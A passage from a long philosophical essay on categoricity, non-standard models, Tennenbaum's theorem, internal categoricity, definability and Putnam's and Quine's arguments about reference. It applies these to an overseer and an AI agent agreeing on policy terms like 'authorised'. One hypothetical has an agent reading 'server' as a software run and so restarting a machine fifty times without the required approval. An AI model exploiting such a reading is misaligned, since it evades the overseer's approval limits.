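Dedekind's minimality condition is about every set that contains a and, for each of its members, the next element. Similarly, the requirement that fixes "authorised" is about sets of parties. First-order logic, which most ontology languages are based on, has variables only for individual things, such as agents or numbers, so the closest we can get is a separate induction axiom for each property that the vocabulary can express. First-order Peano arithmetic, or PA, does this for the natural numbers.

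This substitute isn't strong enough, and we can show why with the *compactness theorem*. According to the theorem, if every finite part of a set of first-order sentences is true in some structure, then there is a structure in which the whole set is true. Take any first-order axioms for "authorised" that are true in every department where the word means reachable from O by a finite chain, however long the chains become. Add a name, Z, and this endless list of sentences:

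- Z is authorised.
- Z is not O.
- O does not delegate to Z.
- No chain of two delegations leads from O to Z.
- No chain of three delegations leads from O to Z, and so on.

Any finite part of the list excludes only chains up to some length n. A department in which Z stands at the end of a single chain of n + 1 delegations satisfies that part and the original axioms. By compactness, some structure satisfies the whole list and the original axioms together, and in that structure Z is authorised but no finite chain leads from O to Z. If the axioms include the recursive definition, an authorised party delegates to Z, another authorised party delegates to that one, and so on backwards forever without reaching O. This can happen even if the axioms ban loops. So no first-order axioms of this kind can force "authorised" to mean what O intended.

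*An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (Hermes and Kirst, 2024) describes the same construction for arithmetic. The construction adds a name c and the sentences "c is not 0", "c is not 1" and so on. The resulting structure satisfies PA but contains an element larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Logicians call this structure a *non-standard model* and the ordinary numbers the *standard model*.

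The problem affects every first-order description of an infinite structure. As Button and Walsh explain, the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem implies that if countably many first-order axioms have an infinite model, they have a model of every infinite size. Isomorphic structures have the same size, so the axioms cannot be categorical. Considering only countable structures, whose elements we can number 0, 1, 2 and so on, doesn't solve the problem. Reid (2018) proves in *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* that PA has as many non-isomorphic countable models as there are real numbers. The proof repeatedly takes a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove and adds either the sentence or its negation, which produces a branching tree of different theories.

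An overseer can avoid the difficulty by limiting the length of the chain. "O reaches this party in at most ten delegations" has a first-order definition, though a long one. Capping the number of parties also works, because a chain that never repeats a party cannot be longer than the cap allows. Most departments would lose little by adopting a generous limit. But "finitely many parties", without a specific number, cannot be expressed in first-order logic, for the same reason that "finite chain" cannot.

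### What second-order logic adds

Second-order logic adds variables for sets, so it can state the requirement of minimality directly:

∀X [(O ∈ X ∧ ∀x ∀y ((x ∈ X ∧ x delegates to y) → y ∈ X)) → every authorised party is in X]

In words, an authorised party belongs to every set X that contains O and everyone to whom a member of X delegates. One such set contains exactly the parties that a finite chain of delegations from O reaches. Z is not in that set, so Z cannot be authorised. For arithmetic, second-order axioms give the modern form of Dedekind's theorem, that all *full* models of second-order PA are isomorphic.

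In a full model, "every set X" covers every set of elements. The logician Leon Henkin also allowed models in which it covers only some of them, as long as there are enough to satisfy the axioms of second-order logic. A Henkin model can leave out the set that would have excluded Z. O and A could then accept the same second-order axiom while A counts Z as authorised, because A's "every set" covers fewer sets than O's.

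If O explains that "every set" means every set without exception, A can interpret those words in its own way too. Putnam argued that nothing in the use of the symbols selects full models over Henkin models. Button and Walsh connect this with his "just more theory" manoeuvre, in which any theory offered to fix an interpretation must itself be interpreted. Second-order logic therefore appears to assume the definiteness it was supposed to provide.

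Halbach and Horsten raise a related objection in *Computational Structuralism* (2005). They regard the collection of all sets of natural numbers as far more problematic than the numbers themselves, because results by Gödel and Cohen suggest that the collection may not be fully determinate. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) similarly objects to justifying the uniqueness of arithmetic by appeal to a much more complex structure. Maddy and Väänänen cite a result of Simpson and Yokoyama that principles weaker than PA are enough for the proof itself. This answers the worry that the proof needs a great deal of set theory, but it doesn't determine which sets "every set" covers.

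Some logicians have tried adding something weaker than full second-order logic. They could add a symbol for "there are finitely many", or one for "there are exactly as many of these as of those". They could also allow an infinitely long sentence stating that everything is 0, or 1, or 2, and so on. Each addition makes arithmetic categorical, but Button and Walsh point out that each requires us to already understand what it was meant to explain, such as "finitely many" or "and so on". *Carnapian Frameworks and Categoricity of Arithmetic via Inferential ω-logics* (2026) claims to avoid this circularity for arithmetic by deriving categoricity from rules of inference, without presupposing those notions.

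A sceptic who uses theorems about first-order logic to cast doubt on "finite" already relies on that idea, because first-order formulas can be of any finite length but cannot be infinite. Button and Walsh attribute this reply to the philosopher Timothy Bays. It is a good reason to doubt that the sceptic can state the problem consistently, but it does not give O a way to find out how A interprets "every set".

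### Fixing the numbers through computation

Agents and people accept axioms about numbers, but they also calculate with them. In 1959, the American logician Stanley Tennenbaum proved that calculation is enough to separate the standard model from the others. *Tennenbaum's theorem* states that if a countable structure satisfies PA and its addition is computable, the structure is isomorphic to the standard model. Addition is computable here if we can label the elements with ordinary numbers so that a program, given the labels of any two elements, always finds the label of their sum.

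The proof shows that a non-standard model with computable addition would let a program do something impossible.

1. There are two lists of numbers with no members in common, each of which a program can print out, such that no program can sort all numbers into two piles with one list in each pile. One example is the code numbers of programs that halt with output 0 and of programs that halt with output 1.
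2. Any non-standard model of PA contains an element c that encodes a correct sorting. The nth prime number divides c exactly when n belongs in the pile with the first list. An ordinary number can encode the sorting only up to some finite stage, but a non-standard element can encode all of it.
3. If addition were computable, a program could find out whether a prime p divides c. It would go through the elements one by one, add p copies of each, and then add each remainder from 0 to p − 1 until the total was c. PA guarantees that exactly one combination works, and p divides c if the remainder is 0.
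4. The program could therefore sort all numbers into the two piles, which step 1 rules out.

Halbach and Horsten used the theorem to explain how people single out the natural numbers. They argued that things can't be numbers unless we could, in principle, work out their sums. Someone who accepts PA and can add therefore has the standard model in mind, up to isomorphism. This person doesn't need the concept of an arbitrary set, or even of finiteness, because only someone explaining their success needs the theorem.

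Mathematicians usually define "computable" in terms of numbers, so using the word to explain what numbers are looks circular. Halbach and Horsten replied that it also has a practical sense, which applies to anyone following a procedure for manipulating symbols. They considered requiring each number to have a symbol, with rules for adding the symbols. But we could verify that every number had a symbol only if we could already recognise the standard numerals. They finally proposed that the intended structures are systems of notation, with computable operations that satisfy PA. Decimal and Roman numerals can both qualify, since the operations on them match. The proposal suits agents, which exchange numerals and calculate with them, but it covers only arithmetic. Halbach and Horsten knew of no comparable condition for set theory.

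The result also depends on which operations have to be computable. Pakhomov (2022), in *How to Escape Tennenbaum's Theorem*, constructed a theory that has a computable non-standard model even though it is equivalent to PA, meaning that each theory can define the other's terms. Its only basic term is a relation S among three things. In the set theory from which he built it, "x is a member of y" means that S(x, y, z) holds for every z. A program can check S for any particular z, but it can't finish checking every z, so S can be computable when membership isn't. Maia (2026), in *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem*, extended Pakhomov's result to some stronger theories. If we define addition from S in Pakhomov's non-standard model, Tennenbaum's theorem implies that this addition is not computable. Halbach and Horsten can therefore exclude the model by requiring addition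 to be computable, but they have to justify choosing addition over S. They argue that adding is part of what people do with numbers.

Button and Smith, in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, object that the circularity remains. A function is computable if a program always produces its value after some finite number of steps, so anyone unsure which structure "finite number" refers to will be equally unsure about "computable". Button and Smith compare Tennenbaum's theorem with the easier theorem that a structure is standard if it satisfies PA and each element has only finitely many elements below it. The easier theorem would not help someone who doubted whether "finitely many" had a definite meaning, and they argue that Tennenbaum's theorem would not either.

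They don't think the practical sense of "computable" helps either. People and machines have only added fairly small numbers. Saying that we could add any two numbers in principle means that we could do so given any finite amount of time, which uses the disputed word "finite" again. *Models and Computability* (2014) goes further and argues that the theorem shows some of our vocabulary for computation is relative to a model. The objection seems right as a reply to someone who really doubts that "finite" is definite. Halbach and Horsten's account may still explain how an agent that can add but has no concept of sets comes to refer to the same numbers as an overseer who takes "finite" for granted.

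Button and Smith doubt that the sceptic has found a genuine problem. They note that parties who accept PA but have non-standard numbers in mind would still give the right answer to every particular sum. O and A could disagree in this way and still always get the same totals, whereas a disagreement about E and F could send a customer's file to the wrong person.

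## Proving that two parties' terms describe the same structure

O and A can prove that they apply "authorised" to the same parties if they already agree on who the overseer is and who delegates to whom. They don't need to settle how A interprets "every set", which O has no way to look up.

### A short proof for "authorised"

Write "authorised₁" for O's term and "authorised₂" for A's. Each accepts three rules for their own term:

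- O is authorised.
- Anyone to whom an authorised party delegates is authorised.
- *Induction*: if O has a property, and every party with the property passes it on to everyone it delegates to, then all authorised parties have the property.

The induction rule does not list the properties it covers, so O and A can each apply it to properties expressed in the other's words. If both are willing to do so, the proof takes three steps.

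1. Consider the property of being authorised₂. By A's first rule, O has this property. By A's second rule, it passes along every delegation.
2. O's induction rule therefore implies that every authorised₁ party is authorised₂.
3. The same argument with the roles exchanged uses A's induction rule and implies that every authorised₂ party is authorised₁.

So the two terms have the same extension. The proof doesn't mention structures or what either party has in mind. Logicians call this kind of result *internal categoricity*. It is a proof, in the parties' own language, that any two systems of terms obeying the axioms are isomorphic. Here the isomorphism matches each party with itself.

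Suppose A actually uses the looser reading, on which O and anyone who has received a task are authorised. In step 3, A's induction rule then implies that D is authorised₁, because O is authorised₁ and every delegation passes that status on. O denies that D is authorised₁, so A has to give up either the rule or its verdict on D.

The proof shows that the two agents' terms agree, but not that they are correct. If agents A and B both count D as authorised, each can accept the induction rule for the other's term, because that term also covers D. They can then complete the proof without discovering that they disagree with the overseer, O. They would find out only by applying the rule to O's term, so an overseer who relies on such a proof should be a party to it.

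O and A could also both make the mistake of counting E and F, who delegate only to each other, and the three steps would still work. In a department of seven parties, they can remove this mistake by applying the rule to another property, "O reaches this party in at most six delegations". O has the property, with zero delegations, and the property passes along every delegation because no shortest chain among seven parties is longer than six. E and F lack the property, so the rule excludes them.

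If there is no limit on the number of parties, no collection of first-order properties is enough to rule out a party, like Z, that no finite chain reaches. The compactness argument that produced Z also produces a structure in which Z is both authorised₁ and authorised₂, and the induction rule is true for every property that O and A can express in first-order logic. In that structure, both terms wrongly include Z even though O and A have proved that the terms agree.

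### Kurt and Michael

The American philosopher Charles Parsons asked the same question about numbers. He imagined two speakers, Kurt and Michael, who both accept the Peano axioms for arithmetic, and asked how one could come to know that the other's numbers are isomorphic to his own. Unlike O and A, who could start from a shared "delegates to", Kurt and Michael start with no shared arithmetical terms, because "number", "zero" and "next" might each mean something different to them.

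In Button and Walsh's argument, N, 0 and s stand for "number", "zero" and "the number after", with a subscript k for Kurt's terms and m for Michael's.

1. Kurt and Michael communicate well enough for each to add the other's vocabulary to his own language.
2. Each can then prove, in second-order logic, that if (N_k, 0_k, s_k) and (N_m, 0_m, s_m) both obey the Peano axioms, there is an isomorphism F between them.
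3. Kurt asserts the axioms for his own terms, and Michael happily asserts them for his.
4. They conclude that F exists.

Parsons defined F by recursion, which means fixing its first value and then saying how to get from each value to the next:

F(0_k) = 0_m
F(s_k(x)) = s_m(F(x))

The rest of the proof follows Dedekind's. It uses Kurt's induction rule to show that F never maps two different numbers to the same number, and Michael's induction rule to show that F reaches every one of Michael's numbers.

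Dedekind's theorem, in its modern form, is about sentences and the full models in which they are true, so it depends on what "every set" covers. Kurt and Michael's theorem is instead a single sentence of second-order logic, which they can derive from the ordinary rules of that logic. Väänänen (2020), in *Tracing Internal Categoricity*, stresses that the derivation is finite and needs no set theory in the background. The theorem also holds in every Henkin model, so Kurt's and Michael's numbers are isomorphic even if "every set" covers less than they suppose, provided that it covers the same sets for both of them. Otherwise, their numbers may not be isomorphic.

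If Kurt and Michael disagree about an arithmetical conjecture, only one of them can be right, because their two sets of axioms, together with the conjecture in Kurt's terms and its denial in Michael's, lead to a contradiction. The theorem does not establish which of them is right, and they may have no way to find out.

Parsons did not want Kurt to rely on second-order logic. According to Maddy and Väänänen, he thought people can understand numbers without the idea of a set, and he doubted that talk of every set has a definite meaning. He hoped an open-ended induction rule would be enough. On this view, when Kurt accepts induction, he commits to applying it to any property he may later understand, including properties expressed in Michael's words. Some philosophers reply that an open-ended rule is itself a piece of second-order logic.

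### When open-ended induction falls short

Maddy and Väänänen asked what Kurt could prove with first-order logic alone. They gave Kurt and Michael separate first-order axioms for "zero" and "next", and let each induction rule cover every property expressible in the combined vocabulary. These axioms aren't enough to produce an isomorphism.

Their counterexample puts two structures side by side with nothing linking them. Kurt's numbers are the standard ones, and Michael's form a non-standard structure in which exactly the same first-order sentences are true. Every first-order sentence in the combined vocabulary that is true of two standard structures placed side by side is also true of this mixed pair. The standard pair satisfies both induction rules, so the mixed pair does too, although Kurt's numbers and Michael's are not isomorphic.

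A two-player game shows how two structures can differ even though they satisfy the same first-order sentences. The first player picks an element from either structure, and the second must answer with an element from the other that stands in the same relations to the elements already picked there. The second player can survive any finite number of rounds fixed in advance, but loses if the game goes on forever. First-order sentences correspond to games of fixed length, so no first-order sentence distinguishes the structures. Maddy and Väänänen conclude that Kurt needs some principle that combines all the finite matchings into a single one.

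O and A didn't have this problem with "authorised", because both terms applied to the same parties and both grew out of the same delegations. The same approach works for arithmetic if we give Kurt and Michael something in common. Maddy and Väänänen describe two first-order theorems that do this:

- In one theorem, a third arithmetic has numbers that include both Kurt's and Michael's. All three induction rules cover the combined vocabulary.
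- In the other theorem, Kurt and Michael have exactly the same objects as their numbers, but each has his own addition and multiplication. Each induction rule covers the other's operations.

Väänänen's paper gives a full proof of the theorem with common objects. The proof uses the fact that a single number can encode a finite list of pairs.

1. Call u and v partners if some number encodes a matching of Kurt's numbers up to u with Michael's numbers up to v. The matching has to pair zero with zero and, after each pair, the next number with the next number.
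2. Kurt's zero has a partner. If u has the partner v, Kurt can encode a matching that is one pair longer, so the number after u has a partner as well. By Kurt's induction rule, all his numbers have partners.
3. By Michael's induction rule, every one of his numbers is the partner of one of Kurt's.
4. Further inductions show that nobody has two partners and that the matching preserves addition and multiplication.

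Each party's induction rule must cover properties stated in the other's terms, because "having a partner" mentions both vocabularies. Suppose Kurt and Michael both take the ordinary numbers as their objects. Kurt has the usual operations, while Michael's operations satisfy PA but form a non-standard structure. Michael's induction rule holds for properties expressed in his own terms. It fails for "is the partner of one of Kurt's numbers", because his zero has this property and the property passes from each number to the next, yet his non-standard numbers lack it. Väänänen describes first-order arithmetic and set theory as "categorical in their own vicinity". In other words, the axioms guarantee a match with any rival structure whose terms we allow in the induction rule, but not with rivals that we describe from outside.

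Maddy and Väänänen think that neither theorem gives Kurt what he wants. If he uses the third arithmetic, he views both systems from a standpoint that belongs to neither speaker, but he was supposed to reason from his own. If he assumes common objects, he must already know that he and Michael are talking about the same things, and it is hard to see what grounds he could have for this. They add that someone who thinks only in first-order terms might never come up with the idea of an isomorphism. They claim that nobody has yet done what Kurt wants, not that it is impossible.

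Assuming common objects is less demanding for O and A. If both use the same identifiers for the entries in an audit log, they can compare which entry each takes to come next. They still need a reason to believe that each identifier refers to the same entry for both.

### Relying on the other party's rule

Each party also needs a reason to think that the other accepts the induction rule in full. Button and Walsh mention that the philosopher Hartry Field asked what justifies Kurt in assuming that Michael will apply induction to terms that Kurt introduces. Michael may say that his rule covers everything, but Kurt then has to work out what Michael means by "everything".

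*Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* sketches one argument for applying one's own rule to the other party's terms. People who accept a rule of this kind intend it to cover every property, and they list the properties they can currently express only because first-order logic gives them no better option. Their original intention therefore covers any new word they learn. This is a good reason to expect a party who understood the rule that way to accept the other's terms. It is less reason to expect the same of an agent that learned the rule only from examples in one vocabulary. O would get better evidence by asking A to apply its rule to "authorised₁" and seeing whether A withdraws its verdict on D.

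Whether the proof is possible also depends on how the parties write the rule. The same paper proves that a theory of many universes of sets is internally categorical under one choice of axioms but not under another. A similar difference can arise with the department's term "authorised". O might write the induction rule in its general form, or list its instances for the words in the current policy. Both versions permit the same conclusions in that vocabulary, but only the general rule covers A's term when A brings its own vocabulary. Shortening a policy by replacing the rule with its present consequences could therefore make the proof impossible without changing any current decision.

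Button and Walsh hold that internal categoricity cannot be used to answer a sceptic who asks how words come to have definite meanings. The theorem that Kurt and Michael prove contains no claim about words, so it can't explain what their words refer to. Parsons's separate answer to the sceptic was that Kurt should simply use his own language to say what his words refer to ("'27' refers to 27"). This leaves open whether anyone else speaks Kurt's language. Button and Walsh use the proof to answer that question, since it shows that Kurt and Michael are engaged in the same practice. The proof does not show whether Kurt's zero and Michael's zero are the same object.

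This may not matter for numbers, but it does for approval levels, because a proof in the style of Kurt and Michael would succeed even if the overseer and the agent put opposite levels at the top.

### People who expect exceptions for large numbers

An overseer can also be the party who does not fully accept the induction rule. Josephine Relaford-Doyle and Rafael Núñez, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, studied how students understand induction. In *When does a 'visual proof by induction' serve a proof-like function in mathematics?* (2017), they used a picture in place of a written proof. In *Characterizing students' conceptual difficulties with mathematical induction using visual proofs* (2020), they used the same method to compare students who had been taught induction at university with students who had not.

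Maddy and Väänänen describe experiments that used a picture to show that the first n odd numbers always add up to a square. One dot stands for 1. Adding three dots around it makes a two-by-two square, adding five more makes a three-by-three square, and so on. The researchers concentrated on students who understood the statement and were willing to extend it a little beyond the cases drawn. They then asked these students whether it might fail for some large number.

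| Answer | Students trained in proof | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| There is surely no such number | About a third | Fewer than 10% |
| Such a number is plausible | 10% | Nearly 40% |

The trained students were mathematics majors with at least a B− in a course that covered induction. More than half of each group gave neither of these answers. One student said "it's too hard to draw a million dots". Another, who studied mathematics and computer science, compared large numbers to inputs too large for a computer's memory.

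Maddy and Väänänen take the results as a sign that people may not share a single concept of number. Some seem to think of numbers as things one could count up to, and expect rules to become unreliable beyond that range. The philosopher Walter Dean has shown that this way of thinking is consistent, using a non-standard structure in which an infinite number represents one too large to reach. Maddy and Väänänen call the findings preliminary. The students may also have doubted that a picture of a few squares proves anything about all numbers, which is a doubt about the evidence and not about induction. *Identifying and Sharpening Student's Conceptions of Induction in a Coursework Context* (2026) describes earlier research that found students who, even after instruction, thought that the starting case was unnecessary or that the step from one case to the next was circular.

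In the department, O might agree that anyone to whom an authorised party delegates is authorised, while thinking of chains with two or three links. If asked about a party at the end of a thousand delegations, O might say that it is of course not authorised. O would then be rejecting the second rule, and the proof would be about a term that O does not use. The question is worth asking before anyone runs the proof. If O objects to the long chain, the policy needs a limit on chain length.

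### Do the agreed terms settle the disputed one?

O and A agreed on some terms and asked whether those terms fixed the meaning of another. The Italian mathematician Alessandro Padoa described a test for this in 1900. Axioms do not define a term by means of the others if there are two structures that satisfy the axioms, contain the same things and agree on every other term, but differ on that term.

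The model finder that searched for two extensions of "authorised" under the recursive definition was applying Padoa's method, and E and F were the difference it found. The method works for other terms too:

- *Ranks above.* Reversing the order of the three levels gives the second structure.
- *High-risk.* Suppose the policy states that every payment above £10,000 is high-risk and that no payment below £100 is. A payment of £5,000 can be high-risk in one structure and not in the other, with every amount unchanged.

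The £5,000 payment is also a case that O can decide, so a failed test tells O what to add to the policy.

In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that Padoa's method works for every undefinable term in first-order logic. If no two structures satisfying the axioms agree on the agreed vocabulary but differ on the disputed term, the axioms imply an explicit definition of that term in the agreed vocabulary. This follows from Craig's interpolation theorem, which states that if one first-order statement implies another, there is a third statement that is implied by the first, implies the second, and uses only the vocabulary they share.

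Let T be the axioms for "authorised" and let T′ be a copy in which "authorised′" replaces it throughout.

1. If no two structures differ in the way Padoa described, then T and T′ together imply that everyone who is authorised is authorised′. A proof of this uses only finitely many axioms, so we can treat T as a single statement.
2. We can rearrange the implication. "T, and x is authorised" implies "if T′, then x is authorised′".
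3. The two sides have only the agreed terms in common. By Craig's theorem, some statement θ(x) in the agreed terms lies between them.
4. Given T, then, whoever is authorised satisfies θ. Removing the primes from the other half shows that, given T, whoever satisfies θ is authorised. So θ is the definition.

An engineer can run a theorem prover and a model finder in parallel. The prover tries to derive from T and T′ that the two terms coincide, while the model finder looks for a finite structure in which they differ. If the agreed terms determine the disputed one, a complete prover will eventually find a proof. If they don't, the model finder will find a counterexample whenever a finite one exists. When the only counterexamples are infinite, both searches may run forever.

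Beth's theorem also shows why the short proof needed its open-ended rule. By compactness, no first-order definition of "authorised" in the agreed terms works in departments of every size. So if O's rule covers only O's words and A's rule covers only A's, there are structures in which the delegations are the same but the two extensions differ. The proof succeeded because each party let the other's term into the rule. A definition in the agreed terms could have replaced that step only if the department's size were capped.

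Padoa's method assumes that both parties interpret the agreed terms the same way. If O counts an informal request as a delegation and A counts only requests in the log, the test can show that "delegates to" determines "authorised" even though O and A still disagree about who is authorised.

### Translating there and back

Sometimes neither party has the other's term, but each can define it. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* gives the example of two people who reason about orderings, one using "less than" and the other "less than or equal to". In the department, O's policy might use "ranks above" while A's records use "ranks at least as high as". A can define "x ranks above y" as "x ranks at least as high as y, and x and y are different levels". O can define "x ranks at least as high as y" as "x ranks above y, or x and y are the same level". Each party can then prove the other's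 axioms, and translating a relation into the other party's terms and back returns the original. Logicians call two such theories *definitionally equivalent*.

An *interpretation* is a more flexible kind of translation. *Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (Gruza, Kołodziejczyk and Łełyk, 2026) illustrates it with fractions. Somebody who has only whole numbers can represent a fraction as a pair (k, l) with l not zero, and treat (k, l) and (p, q) as the same fraction when kq = pl. So an interpretation may build each of the other party's objects out of several of one's own, and may redefine when two objects count as the same.

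Two theories are *bi-interpretable* if each interprets the other and each can prove that translating into the other and back produces a structure isomorphic to the original. This is much stronger than having an interpretation in each direction. Suppose A's system stores every delegation as a record with a sender and a receiver, while O's has only the relation "delegates to". A can define the relation by saying that x delegates to y when there is a record from x to y, and O can build records out of pairs of parties. But if O has given A two separate tasks, A's system holds two records, and translating them into O's vocabulary and back produces only one. Every record is preserved only if the axioms allow at most one record from a given sender to a given receiver.

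Two parties can translate each other's statements perfectly and still use a word differently. *Loose Inductive Set Theories* (Glazer and Meadows, 2026) gives a simple example, restated here with the term "can override". One agent holds that every approval level can override itself, and the other holds that no level can. They may agree about all pairs of different levels. Each can translate the other's statements by adding or removing the cases in which a level overrides itself, so their theories are definitionally equivalent, even though only the first agent accepts "level 2 can override level 2".

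A theory is *tight* if any two bi-interpretable extensions of it in its own vocabulary have the same consequences. The logician Albert Visser proved that Peano arithmetic (PA) is tight. So if Kurt and Michael each add their own beliefs to PA and can translate perfectly in both directions, they already accept the same sentences, word for word.

Ali Enayat introduced *solidity*, a stronger condition about structures. Suppose that a structure M satisfies a theory's axioms, that we can define within M a structure N satisfying the same axioms, and that we can define within N a copy of M. Suppose also that we can define within M an isomorphism between M and the copy. If the theory is solid, we can always define within M an isomorphism between M and N as well. N therefore has the same structure as M whenever it preserves enough information to recover M in this way. Enayat proved that PA and the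 standard set theory ZF are both solid, although neither is categorical.

Recent work has asked how much of these theories the result depends on. In *Corrigendum & Addendum to: Categoricity-like Properties in the First Order Realm*, Enayat and Łełyk (2026) corrected their 2024 proof that weakened versions of ZF are neither tight nor solid if they keep only ZF's consequences below a fixed level of logical complexity, measured by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate. They also withdrew a claim that one way of writing set theory is internally categorical, because a lemma in its proof was false. They had neither a new proof of that claim nor a counterexample.

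Gruza and colleagues constructed solid theories of arithmetic that are weaker than PA and do not imply the full induction rule. Their axioms require, roughly, that either PA holds or the numbers form one carefully chosen structure. Every previously known solid theory with a minimal amount of arithmetic did imply full induction, which made induction seem the likely source of tightness and solidity. Glazer and Meadows showed that full induction does not guarantee either property, because Kripke-Platek set theory, a weaker relative of ZF, is neither tight nor solid even with induction for every definable property of sets.

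A protocol vocabulary with a few axioms about approval levels is much closer to the "can override" example than to PA. Two agents with a flawless translation table could still attach opposite rules to the same word, and an agent would then misread a message that reached it untranslated. The overseer can catch this particular mismatch by asking both agents, in the same words, whether a level can override itself.

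## Tying terms to particular things in the world

Two parties can give the same answer to every question O asks them and still be talking about different things. Suppose an agent orders the approval levels upside down. O can detect this by asking whether the agent accepts "3 ranks above 1", but only if O and the agent use each numeral for the same level. If the agent has also swapped the numerals, it accepts the sentence and O doesn't detect the error. Hilary Putnam's *permutation argument* is based on this possibility and applies to any set of axioms, including categorical ones.

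### Exchanging two servers

Suppose the department runs two servers. Customers use the machine m₁, which O calls "production". Engineers try out new software on m₂, which O calls "staging". O accepts three sentences:

- Production holds customer records.
- Staging does not hold customer records.
- Staging passes software to production.

Now exchange the two machines in the interpretation of every term:

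| Term | O's interpretation | Exchanged interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "production" | m₁ | m₂ |
| "staging" | m₂ | m₁ |
| "holds customer records" | {m₁} | {m₂} |
| "passes software to" | {(m₂, m₁)} | {(m₁, m₂)} |

"Production holds customer records" is still true, because "production" now refers to m₂ and m₂ belongs to {m₂}. The other two sentences are also still true.

The same goes for any other sentence. The exchange is a function π with π(m₁) = m₂, π(m₂) = m₁ and π(x) = x for everything else. A name that used to refer to x now refers to π(x), and a relation term now applies to π(x) and π(y) exactly when it used to apply to x and y. Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values. So do sentences built with "not", "and" and "or", which depend only on the truth values of their parts. A sentence about every machine also keeps its truth value, because π only rearranges the machines,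 leaving none out.

Button and Walsh note that the construction works with any one-to-one matching, even one that brings in new objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* gives an example with three true sentences about which of the sprinters Bolt, Powell and Gatlin are Jamaican. The sentences stay true if the names refer instead to the numbers 3, 5 and 4 and "is Jamaican" means "is odd".

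If A has the exchanged interpretation and O tells it to wipe staging, A would still erase m₂, as O wants, and not the customer records on m₁. The exchange also reinterprets "wipes", so for A the sentence "A wipes staging" is true exactly when A erases m₂. A complete exchange makes no difference to anything A says or does. A partial exchange is more dangerous. A might confuse the servers' names and what they hold, while its delete command still erases whichever machine it connects to. But O can catch a partial exchange through any term that the exchange doesn't reinterpret, for example by asking A for production's network address.

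### Rabbits and restarts

W. V. Quine, another American philosopher, had earlier raised a doubt about reference by imagining a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit", or "stage of a rabbit" (a brief slice of the animal's life). Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a part and a stage of one. The speaker would therefore agree to "gavagai?" on the same occasions whichever the word meant (Quine made this pattern of agreement into a test of its own), and pointing can't show which meaning is right. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and could do so in a way that fits any of the three meanings.

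Quine called this the *inscrutability of reference*. He held that there was "no fact of the matter", not that the linguist had failed to find the speaker's hidden meaning. This seemed to leave no difference between referring to a rabbit and referring to one of its parts. Quine considered that absurd, so he proposed that talk of reference makes sense only relative to a background language. 林 (2000), in *蒯因的語意窘境*, argues that the proposal fails because, by Quine's own standards, no evidence settles which language a person is speaking either.

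Something similar can happen in the department. Under O's policy, no server may restart more than once a day without approval, and by "server" O means a machine. A takes a server to be one run of the software, from start-up to shutdown. Whenever a machine is working, a run is in progress, so O and A agree every time they check whether a server is there. But on A's reading, each restart ends one server and begins another, so no server reaches the limit and A can restart the machine fifty times without asking. Unlike the linguist, O and A probably already agree on "the same" and on how to count, so O can expose the mismatch by asking how many servers the department has had this week.

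In Putnam's case, the rival candidate for "production" is a different machine, perhaps in another building. Quine's rival candidates occupy the same place at the same time, and whatever affects the rabbit also affects a part and a stage of it. Quine later used swaps like Putnam's too. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, says Quine's favourite argument for inscrutability was reinterpretation by "proxy functions", which replace each thing with another. Müller (2004), in *Echte ontologische Alternativen*, finds these later examples less interesting than the rabbit parts because they offer no real alternative to our usual idea of what counts as the same thing.

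### What could tie a word to a thing

Many philosophers reply to Putnam that a word refers to whatever its use traces back to. On Saul Kripke's account, somebody first names a thing, and later speakers pick up the name from earlier ones in a chain that leads back to it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with Luke, a student who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano. In that sentence, Peano is wrongly credited with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though everything he believes about Peano fits Gödel.

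Putnam himself had defended this kind of view in 1975. He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

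An engineer called m₁ "production" when installing it, O learned the name from the engineer, and A learned it from O. Since m₂ plays no part in this history, the causal reply rules out the exchanged interpretation. The reply works less well if the department moves its customers to a new machine, m₃, because the name's history still begins with m₁ even though everybody now means m₃. David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thought that causal theories often work but that causes and descriptions sometimes pick out different things, and m₃ seems to be such a case. The causal reply also doesn't settle whether A uses "server" to mean the machine or its current run, because both have been part of every conversation about the server.

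Putnam also gives the example of people who cannot tell an elm from a beech. Their word "elm" still refers to elms, partly because they defer to people who know trees. Agents can defer in the same way to a standards body or to the department's register of servers. This works only if the expert's own use of the word is linked to the right thing and everyone defers to the same expert. If O relies on the department's policy for "authorised" and A relies on the Model Context Protocol's specification, they still disagree about D even though each defers properly.

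Lewis preferred a reply based on the things themselves. He thought that some things and classes are more *eligible* to be meant than others because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. For example, silver things form a more eligible class than metal things. An object made up of the coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe is much less eligible than any of its parts, though he could still refer to it. The shorter a thing's definition in terms of the basic properties of physics, the more eligible Lewis took it to be. On his account, the right interpretation best balances choosing eligible referents with making people's beliefs true.

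Eligibility counts against the exchanged interpretation of "holds customer records", under which the term would cover every machine in the department with customer records except m₁, plus m₂, which has none. But Lewis conceded in a footnote that rabbit-stages are hardly less eligible than rabbits. Eligibility may also favour the wrong reading of a policy term. The looser reading of "authorised" has a shorter definition than O's, so an agent that prefers simple classes could settle on it. Then only O's verdict on D, or on someone like D, would count against that reading.

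Wolfgang Schwarz reads Lewis's proposal more narrowly. He thinks Lewis meant it to make some sentences false that would otherwise count as true, not to choose referents for individual words. If he is right, Lewis never meant it to decide between O's interpretation and the exchanged one, because both make the same sentences true.

### The link and a sentence about the link

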